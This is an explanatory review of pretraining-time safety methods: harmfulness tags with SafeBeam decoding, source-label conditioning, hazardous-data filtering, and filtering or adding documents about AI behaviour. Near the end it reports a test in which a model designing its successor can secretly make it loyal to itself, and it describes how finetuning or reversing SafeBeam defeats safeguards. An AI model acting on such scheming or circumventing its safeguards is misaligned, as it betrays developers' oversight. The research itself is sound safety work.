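Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined a tag for harmful text with changes to the text itself. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, and their pipeline began by scoring web text from 0 (safe) to 5 for harm. Two classifiers scored each text and the higher score counted, because the team cared more about catching harmful text than about sparing harmless text. It then used the scores in four ways:

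- Filtering separated the text that scored 0 from everything else.
- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
- Text with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and gives a reason. The team also turned these dialogues into essays about the ethics involved, which it calls moral education.
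- A special token marked unsafe passages. The team inserted this harmfulness tag at random points, filling 5% of the positions in a passage, and never put it in safe text.

Unlike the two tokens in conditional training, the tag has no "good" counterpart and appears throughout a passage instead of in front of it. The model therefore has to estimate at every position whether a tag might come next.

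The main test measured the attack success rate, which is how often a model complied with harmful requests. All the models first received the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusals, and afterwards they all did well. The team then finetuned them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems unrelated to safety. This nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's attack success rate, to 38.8%. The table shows the rate after maths finetuning as the team added each step, along with the average score on nine general benchmarks.

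| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Adding rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Adding harmfulness tags | about 8% | not given |

Filtering on its own made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each later step helped, and the tags cut the remaining rate by more than half. But each step builds on the ones before it, so the table doesn't show how well tags would work alone.

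The team also trained a model with the tag only in post-training. After maths finetuning, its attack success rate was about 30%, almost four times that of the model with tags in pretraining. This agrees with the earlier result on small models, and the post-training here was more realistic. It was still fairly light and not the best available, and finetuning on a few thousand maths problems undid much of its effect.

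The loss of capability appears small. The average on the general benchmarks barely moved, although the score on the maths problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7% after the team added refusals and moral education. The paper is less consistent about harmless requests that sound harmful. Its introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals, but in its test on 300 such requests, the safety-pretrained model was more helpful than the ordinary one.

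### SafeBeam

The harmfulness tag is most useful with a generation method called SafeBeam, which modifies beam search. In beam search, a program keeps several partial texts (beams) at once, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and retains the extensions with the highest overall probability. SafeBeam adds a check on the tag. At each step it

1. extends every beam with its most likely next tokens,
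2. runs the model on each extended text to find the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next,
3. discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, and
4. keeps the most likely of the remaining candidates as the new beams.

In an invented example with a single beam, the text so far is "The quickest way into a locked car is to", and there are four candidates for the next word.

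| Next word | Probability | Probability of the tag afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| smash | 0.40 | 0.035 | Discarded |
| call | 0.30 | 0.004 | Chosen |
| force | 0.15 | 0.040 | Discarded |
| ask | 0.10 | 0.003 | Kept, but less likely than "call" |

Ordinary beam search would continue with "smash", but SafeBeam continues with "call", presumably followed by "a locksmith". The tag never has to appear in the output.

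The tag probabilities look low because tags fill only 5% of positions even in harmful text. If the tag probability depended only on the words, a value of 0.035 would imply an estimated 70% chance that the text was harmful (0.035 / 0.05). In principle, the absence of earlier tags should lower that estimate. A harmful passage in the training data would have only about a 0.6% chance of going 100 tokens without a tag ($0.95^{100}$), so the lack of tags alone makes a long text look safe. This affects all candidates at a given step equally, so SafeBeam can still rank them, but it would be a problem for a method that used a fixed threshold.

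However, ranking means that SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates. If they are all harmless, it may needlessly discard the best one, and if they are all harmful, it still keeps the least harmful half. The check also requires much more computation. With ten beams and ten candidate tokens for each, the model has to evaluate 100 texts for every token it writes, where ordinary beam search would evaluate ten.

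SafeBeam also protects a model only while its developer controls how it generates text. Anyone who has the parameters can go back to ordinary sampling, or reverse the ranking to look for the most harmful continuation. Any remaining safety then has to come from the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education.

### When to start

Maini and colleagues applied their changes from the first token. Much of the same team then tested whether this was the best time in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout pretraining, which amounts to filtering. They also repeated the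 comparison without the tags.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated text:

| Test of safety | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further finetuning on maths | 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

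The clearest differences appeared after the maths finetuning. The attack strings in the last row are character sequences that an algorithm adjusts until a particular model complies with a harmful request. SafeBeam resisted them much better when the model's training had begun with a period of safe text, although starting with the tags was best for SafeBeam in every other test. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

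Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs to learn language and general knowledge before it can absorb lessons about safety properly, while SafeBeam needs a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes all of pretraining to build. A simpler explanation for SafeBeam is that the amount of tagged text may matter more than the timing, since a model that starts at 0% sees more of it than one that starts at 60%. The team replies that more of the new data did not consistently make models safer. That is a good answer for ordinary sampling, where the middle starting points often did best, but a weaker one for SafeBeam, where the model with the most tagged text usually did best. Giving every model the same amount of tagged text at different times would separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

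The team also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell safe text from harmful text using only the activations in a model's last layer. The probe separated the two most cleanly in models trained with the tags from the start. Without tags, an early start helped only slightly. So the tags seem to change how the model represents harmful text, as well as giving SafeBeam something to measure. But a probe can find a distinction that the model makes little use of, so the safety tests are better evidence of control.

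The effect on harmless requests again depended on the generation method. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, models that started earlier refused somewhat more often, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful. The test also counted a response as a refusal if the model produced the harmfulness tag, since generation then stopped and a developer could substitute a standard refusal. The paper's abstract reports no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but this is true only of ordinary sampling. SafeBeam with an early start gives the strongest protection after finetuning, so developers who want that protection should expect to refuse a few more legitimate requests.

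### Whether two labels are enough

With only two labels, the model trains on many examples of each, and nobody has to choose among thousands of names when using the model. Two labels may be all a developer needs for something that is unwanted everywhere, such as a leaked credit card number.

A label causes problems when it also covers harmless text. The detector that Korbak and colleagues used for personal information looked for card numbers and email addresses, but also for the names of people, places and organisations. Any sentence with a match counted as bad, so "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would probably have had the same label as a stranger's home address. A model that closely followed the "good" token would avoid such names, which would make it safe for drafting anonymous case notes but nearly useless for writing an encyclopaedia.

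Their toxicity label had a similar problem. A sentence counted as good only if Detoxify gave it a toxicity probability below about 0.0006, so "bad" probably covered many sentences that few readers would find offensive. A novelist who wanted a rude character could ask for "bad" text, but the same label covers both mild sarcasm and slurs. Prabhumoye and colleagues avoided some of this by leaving the middle of the scale unlabelled, which makes the two labels cleaner but means users can't ask for anything in between.

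Maini and colleagues used 14 categories, such as fraud and harassment, to describe what was in their corpus, but they tagged all unsafe text with the same token. SafeBeam therefore can't be made less strict about malware for a security company, for example, while staying strict about harassment. Scoring errors add to the problem. One classifier they tested gave a humorous article about robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5, with self-harm and radiation exposure as the stated reasons. They chose other classifiers for the corpus, but the final combination still scored some harmless text as harmful. A model trained on such labels will learn to avoid some harmless subjects too.

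Adding more labels, the obvious solution, creates other difficulties. Three independent yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, but twenty have about a million, most of which will appear rarely or never in the training data. The labels also have to be chosen before training begins. *Plug and Play Language Models* set out to compare its method with CTRL on seven topics but found no matching CTRL codes for two of them, the military and space. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) criticizes conditional training in general because preparing the data takes a lot of work and the resulting large model is restricted to the codes in its dataset.

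In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues replace the label with short written reflections on safety. They insert these regularly into the corpus and train the model to assess what it has just read. They argue that a model can combine individually harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful, which tags that judge each passage separately would miss. A written reflection can at least take the preceding context into account and state what is wrong with it, so it could in principle treat the same sentence differently in a history lesson and in a threat.

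## Source and topic labels placed before documents

Tagging training text as good or bad made it possible to control language models with little loss of general ability. Labels that name a document's source or topic might also improve that ability.

### MeCo

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton start from the observation that pages on one subject can differ greatly by source. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, appears in biographies and also in jokes about cooking. Their method, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), supplies the source in two stages:

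1. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" comes before each document. The loss covers only the document, because training the model to predict the address too slightly lowered its test scores.
2. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the documents come without addresses, so that the model also works when nobody supplies one.

In the main experiment, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text averaged 56.7% over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data and compute.

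A one-point gain is small, and half of it came from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, where the score rose by 5.2 points. The team ran each experiment only once. To estimate the noise, they reran the last tenth of the ordinary run on three different sets of data, and the average varied by only about 0.1 points, though this misses any variation that arises earlier in training. I put more weight on the repeats in other settings.

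The gain was 1.1 and 0.8 points on two other corpora. It was 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but only 0.2 points at 600 million. The MeCo model's loss on held-out text was about the same as the ordinary model's, so MeCo did not improve text prediction in general.

### What the address must contain

Gao and colleagues then varied the label to see which part of it mattered:

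| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Ending of the address ("org") | 56.2% |
| Site ("en.wikipedia.org") | 56.7% |
| Full address of the page | 56.8% |
| A random string for each site | 56.7% |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6% |

The random strings carry no meaning, so a label apparently needs only to mark which documents belong together. The score fell when the team kept the most common addresses and replaced the rest with "unknown", so rare sites contributed too. Written topics, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well as addresses, but producing them took roughly as much compute as training the model.

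The team suggests that the model may learn which groups of documents are most worth learning from, or that the grouping may help it organise what it learns. These experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

Although the cooldown removes the addresses, the finished model still responds to them. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as "www.factquizmaster.com", and put it before the questions. This raised MeCo's average by 0.5 points, from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the ordinary model's by 0.1 points.

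Addresses had a larger effect on questions asked without solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, MeCo scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The paper's introduction attributes a gain of about six points to an invented address, but the detailed results list that gain under Fact Monster, which is a real site. The evidence that invented addresses help is therefore mostly the half-point rise in the average.

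To measure harmful output, the team repeated the Detoxify test that Korbak and colleagues had used. Starting the text with "en.wikipedia.org" made toxic output from the model trained with addresses several times rarer than in ordinary generation without an address. The address also reduced toxicity in the ordinary model, though by less. But an address changes subject and style as well as toxicity, so a developer who wants a civil chat partner may get text that reads like an encyclopaedia entry. The samples were also generated from the address alone, so the test doesn't show whether the address would still reduce toxicity when a prompt is written to draw out abuse.

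### Which labels speed up training

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label on 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Only full web addresses helped. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and the topic and format labels from WebOrganizer made no clear difference. The team also failed to reproduce the gain from MeCo, and suggests that differences in data, models or evaluation software could be responsible.

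A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), tried more detailed labels and also placed labels after the text. The model can use a label that comes before the text but has to predict one that comes after it, so placing labels at the end is a simple form of concept supervision. The paper's scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Label | Possible values | Before the text | After the text |
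|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | Unlimited | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Rounded quality score | 3 | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Detailed quality score | About 25 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | 576 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | Unlimited | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The detailed quality score and the address each saved about 40% of the training tokens when placed before the document, and the free wording saved about 20% in the same position. The best labels placed after the document also saved about 20%. Combining two helpful labels gave no further gain.

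Fan, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that fine detail makes a label placed before a document useful. But the number of possible values can't be the whole explanation, since about 25 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format didn't. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) also complicates the explanation. It labelled documents by source, type of content and how quickly the information goes out of date, which gives 440 combinations. Further training of the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model with these labels raised its average from 52.4% to 53.5%, while the same text without labels lowered it to 51.6%. But over half of that rise came from one benchmark, and leaving out any one of the three labels lowered the average by less than 0.2 points.

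Part of the benefit may not need labels. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the same five blank tokens before every document, the average rose to 47.1%. The model's attention to these tokens varied with the document's quality, so it seems to have used them to sort documents on its own.

### Topic labels as controls

The fixed topic and format labels that did nothing for training speed turned out to be good controls. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi strengthened their effect with a technique called guidance. At each step the model scores every possible next token twice, once without the label ($\ell_\varnothing$) and once with it ($\ell_c$), and the program combines the scores:

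$$\ell = \ell_\varnothing + \gamma(\ell_c - \ell_\varnothing).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ is the same as using the label normally, and larger values amplify the label's effect. If a token scores 2 without the label and 3 with it, $\gamma = 1.5$ gives it a score of 3.5.

GPT-4o gave continuations of 50 health prompts scores out of 10. The model trained with topic labels averaged 8.0 without a label, 8.3 with "Health" and "Knowledge Article", and 9.1 with guidance set to 1.5. An ordinary model given the same text stayed between 7.7 and 7.8. On history prompts, guidance raised the labelled model's score from 5.4 to 7.2, and the ordinary model reached 6.0. Web addresses gave smaller improvements with guidance, to 8.7 on health and 6.7 on history.

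Too much guidance can make the model state falsehoods that fit the labels. With the labels "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog" and $\gamma = 4$, it wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because he wore too much jewelry.

### Labels in artificial grammars

Training a model with labels can also make it worse at working without one. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with artificial languages whose labels they knew exactly. Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of five steps, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, and the symbols after the fifth step are the text. Each step has two possible sets of rules, and a text uses only one of them in that step, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. The label identifies the set used at each step.

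The team trained models with labels that covered none, one, three or all five of the steps. Half of the texts had the label in front and half had blanks. The models then continued new texts without any label. The table shows how often the continuations were grammatical.

| Steps covered by the label | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
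| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given five tokens, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. Given 25 or more, they matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary model. Simple classifiers trained on the activations showed the same pattern. After five tokens, they could identify the grammar from the ordinary model's activations but did little better than chance on activations from the models trained with detailed labels. Most of this gap had disappeared by 50 to 100 tokens.

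Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of weighted average as in the earlier example of the insult. For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and possible labels $j$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x).$$

The first factor is how well the model writes once it knows the label, and the second is how well it infers the label from the prompt. Training on labelled text improves the first skill but gives no practice in the second, because the label is already given.

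If this account is right and the models couldn't infer the grammar after five tokens, they should have predicted the next token worse than the ordinary model did. But their loss at that position matched the ordinary model's to within 0.0001. The grammar test is stricter, since one wrong token anywhere makes the whole text fail, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 81% and 0%.

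### Guessing the source from three words

An invented example shows how the two skills trade off. A corpus is half encyclopaedia and half joke forum, and the prompt is "The moon is". The next word is often "Earth's" in the encyclopaedia, but "Earth's" has a probability of only 0.02 on the forum.

An ordinary model learns that each word of this prompt multiplies the odds of the encyclopaedia over the forum by 1.6. After three words the odds are $1.6^3$, or about 4 to 1, which puts a weight of 0.80 on the encyclopaedia. A model trained with source labels has had less training in inferring the source from the text, and gets a factor of only 1.1 from each word. Its odds are $1.1^3$, or about 1.3 to 1, for a weight of 0.57. But it has learned encyclopaedia text better, and gives "Earth's" a probability of 0.33 there, against 0.30 for the ordinary model.

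| Model | Weight after 3 words | "Earth's" after 3 words | "Earth's" after 50 similar words | "Earth's" with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 0.80 | 0.245 | 0.300 | Label has no learned meaning |
| Trained with labels | 0.57 | 0.197 | 0.327 | 0.330 |

Even a factor of 1.1 per word gives odds of about 117 to 1 after 50 words. By then the labelled model's weak inference no longer matters, and it does better because it knows the source better.

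In *Beyond URLs*, classifiers were slightly better at identifying topics from the activations of models trained with detailed labels. The same effect could explain this result, which seems to contradict the grammar study. The classifiers used activations from the 100th token of most documents, and by that point the models in the grammar study had also largely caught up.

### What the unlabelled phase repairs

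When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses until the end of training and tested the model without them, it averaged 50.3%, more than five points below the ordinary model. A cooldown, which left the addresses out for the last 10% of training, raised the average to 56.7%. Extending the cooldown to 20% gave 56.8%, and mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training gave 56.4%. The model therefore needs some unlabelled text but not much, and the timing of that text matters little.

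This quick recovery suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge but couldn't use it without an address in front of the text. Part of the problem may have been the unfamiliar format. It is less clear whether the cooldown also restores the ability to infer a source from a few words. The grammar models still failed on short prompts even though half of their training texts had no label. Most of the MeCo benchmarks use long prompts, with five solved examples before each question.

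Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested both long and short prompts, with 10% of their documents unlabelled. Given five examples, the model trained with web addresses scored 47.8%, against 46.7% for the ordinary model. With no examples, the benefit nearly disappeared, at 46.9% against 46.7%. The model trained with quality scores fell behind the ordinary model on the short prompts, scoring 45.8%. Models probably rely less on web addresses than on the detailed grammar labels, because addresses give much less information about the exact words that follow. Higuchi and colleagues accordingly advise against labels that contain more than a model could infer from a typical prompt.

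Developers can avoid the problem by supplying the label when they use the model. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news labelled with its web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They counted how often a model's preference between two answers switched correctly when the country in the prompt changed. Among models with 3 billion parameters, the one trained with labels switched correctly on 24.1% of the question pairs, and an ordinary model given the same country did so on 21.4%, so most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt and training with labels added a little.

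The practice has also spread beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, was trained on texts preceded by labels for their content type, language, domain and source. Its developers first trained it to predict these labels as well as the text, then dropped the labels from the loss once they expected it to have learned to use them. Someone still has to choose a label when such a model is in use, unless the model predicts its own, as in Castillo and colleagues' method.

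## Removing labelled documents

Filtering removes unwanted text from the training data, whereas control tokens and source labels leave it in. Researchers have tried to use filtering to limit what models know, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, and to change how they behave, such as whether they deceive their developers when they could gain by it. So far, filtering has worked better on knowledge than on behaviour.

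### The word list and the classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't monitor what people do with it, and a few hundred steps of finetuning are usually enough to undo the safeguards that post-training adds. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, therefore tried to train models that never learned hazardous biology in the first place. Its filter has two stages:

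1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a program searched the whole corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the total, stayed in without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated the probability that each was hazardous. It had learned from about 198,000 examples, including hazardous and ordinary biology that experts had labelled. The filter removed every document above a threshold.

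Building the filter and running it on all the data added only 0.83% to the compute for training one model, because the first stage is a simple text search and the classifier in the second stage processes less than a tenth of the corpus.

The team also tried the word list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. Adding the classifier in the final phase lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. This share was still high because the team set the classifier's threshold at a probability of about 0.01, preferring to lose harmless documents rather than keep hazardous ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 2.02% of the same data. The classifier therefore rated more than half of the documents removed at the lower threshold as probably harmless.

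### Scores on hazardous and general knowledge

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a safe stand-in for weapons-related biology. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. It also made a version that presents each option separately and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

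| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

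Every filtered model did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but all of them still did somewhat better than guessing when the options were shown. This advantage may come from test-taking tricks that the team failed to screen out.

General ability did not fall much. The apparent improvement in the third row comes almost entirely from one benchmark, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering helps. The score on the test of academic knowledge fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the word list alone and barely changed when the classifier checked the final phase.

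### Finetuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that they applied to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network to scramble its activations on hazardous text and leave them alone on other text. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well. Circuit breaking gave lower scores when the questions included answer options, and filtering gave lower scores when they didn't.

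O'Brien and colleagues finetuned each model on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers over 10,000 steps, using roughly 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues used in their main attack. The filtered models resisted this better than any of the models with only post-training safeguards, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also made circuit breaking wear off quickly, but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the network. A developer who releases a filtered model doesn't have to worry that a customer will restore the knowledge by accident.

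O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker able to run 100 steps of finetuning can probably run many thousands. They argue that getting good data is harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Finetuning on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had scored as most hazardous restored less knowledge than finetuning on the scientific papers did. But they expect that an attacker with everything the filter removed would do better.

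### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular paper's abstract but would struggle to answer without it. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. This is a serious limit of filtering when a model has a search tool, because the model can find the missing text itself.

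Circuit breaking helped here, because it interferes with how the model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. No combination of defences worked when a model was finetuned and then also given the abstract. Filtering is therefore most useful against someone who lacks the information and can't easily look it up.

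### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, concentrated on how to choose the classifier. They compared these approaches:

- a small language model finetuned on examples of harmful and harmless text
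- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written rules about what to flag
- a comparison of two models, which flags a document if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
- a very cheap classifier based on words and pairs of words
- a search for names on a list of sensitive terms

They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had Claude write some, by answering harmless science questions and hazardous ones. The large model with written rules came first, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small finetuned model came second, with 0.94. (They left the name search out of this test because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.)

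The large model took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so the team filtered with the small model, either alone, with the name search, or with the large model as a second step, and pretrained new models on the results. Adding the name search brought no consistent benefit. Adding the large model made the filter useless, and scores on hazardous questions rose slightly. The large model had been the best classifier on the synthetic test, but it probably failed here because real web pages look quite different from answers written by Claude. O'Brien and colleagues also used a second step, and theirs worked after learning from documents that experts had labelled. This contrast fits the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that harm in this area is easier to convey through examples than through written rules.

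Anthropic's chosen filter lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed about a third to a half of the advantage when the answer options were shown, and at least 84% when they were hidden. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different selections of questions and Anthropic's unfiltered model had less hazardous knowledge to begin with.

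Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt performance on chemistry and biology. They did not test whether finetuning would restore the hazardous knowledge, and their post does not include the size of the models or the share of documents removed.

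### Removing documents about AI

Chen and colleagues also propose filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. The concern is that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI may act like the AI in those stories when someone addresses it as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

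To test the idea, they started from the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* and trained others of the same size with different amounts of text about AI. They used word lists to flag documents that discussed AI in general or portrayed intelligent machines and other non-human characters negatively. These made up 9.30% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 7.88% in the final phase. They trained one model without the flagged documents. They trained two others with them and added synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The AI behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

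The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The team wrote synthetic documents to match the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 that came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

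| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and a model with both did about as well as one with only the added examples. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their added documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The filtered training data had almost no examples of an AI in such a situation, so the model had little good or bad behaviour to copy.

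The scores are low partly because the training documents closely matched the test, with roughly 2,800 good examples for each question in the first column. The second column is better evidence because the team wrote no documents for those questions. But those questions cover similar dangers in the same two-answer format, and the models were too small to test on long tasks with real tools, so it remains unclear whether they would behave well there.

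### After post-training

All the models then had the same post-training, with about 150,000 safety examples in its first stage. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned answer on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The filtered model also remained well above 9%. Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

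The comparison favours pretraining, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at the same behaviour could have closed some of the gap. The good examples also worked when they came late. A model that saw them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw about ten times as many throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore train an existing model on them instead of starting again.

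Across seven capability benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the filtered one 48%, the one with good examples throughout training 45%, and those with good examples added late 47%. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal. That seems an understatement for the model that saw good examples throughout, which lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. The models that saw them late lost 6 points on a test of academic knowledge. Some of these differences may be chance, because the team had the budget for only one training run per model.

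O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible but speculative explanation for why filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. Rudeness or a willingness to deceive doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost any text about people. The drop from 45% to 31% shows that filtering can still shift behaviour somewhat, although removing toxic text may also make refusals harder to teach.

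### A document with 40 unwanted tokens

Suppose a web page on the history of a laboratory has 1,000 tokens, and a developer wants to exclude one 40-token paragraph. Removing the page also discards 960 useful tokens, while keeping it leaves all 40 unwanted tokens in the training data. A classifier that scores whole documents may well keep the page, since 96% of it is harmless. Filtering by token, as Rathi and Radford do, could in principle remove only the paragraph.

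A rule that counts words is also more likely to remove long documents. If listed terms turn up by chance once in every 2,000 tokens of ordinary text, a page of 1,000 tokens has about a 9% chance of containing two or more, and a report of 10,000 tokens has a 96% chance. A word list on its own would therefore remove nearly every long report, which is one reason to add a classifier.

This waste would probably do more harm to a large developer's model than the experiments show. All three teams replaced the removed documents with other text, so their filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered ones. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find would have to repeat some of it or use worse text.

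### Text by and about minorities

A filter can also remove some groups' text more than others'. In 2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reported this for models trained on web text after researchers at DeepMind had removed documents with high toxicity scores. With the strictest filter, a model of 1.4 billion parameters predicted web text about as well as an ordinary model a third of its size. The ordinary model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about female actors. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about any other ethnic group in the test, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

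*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in methods that act on an already trained model, such as finetuning on non-toxic text and steering during generation. One steering method roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

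Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and because much abuse is aimed at minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" become associated with toxicity. Any method that relies on these labels can inherit the bias, and Xu and colleagues expect this to include training with control tokens.

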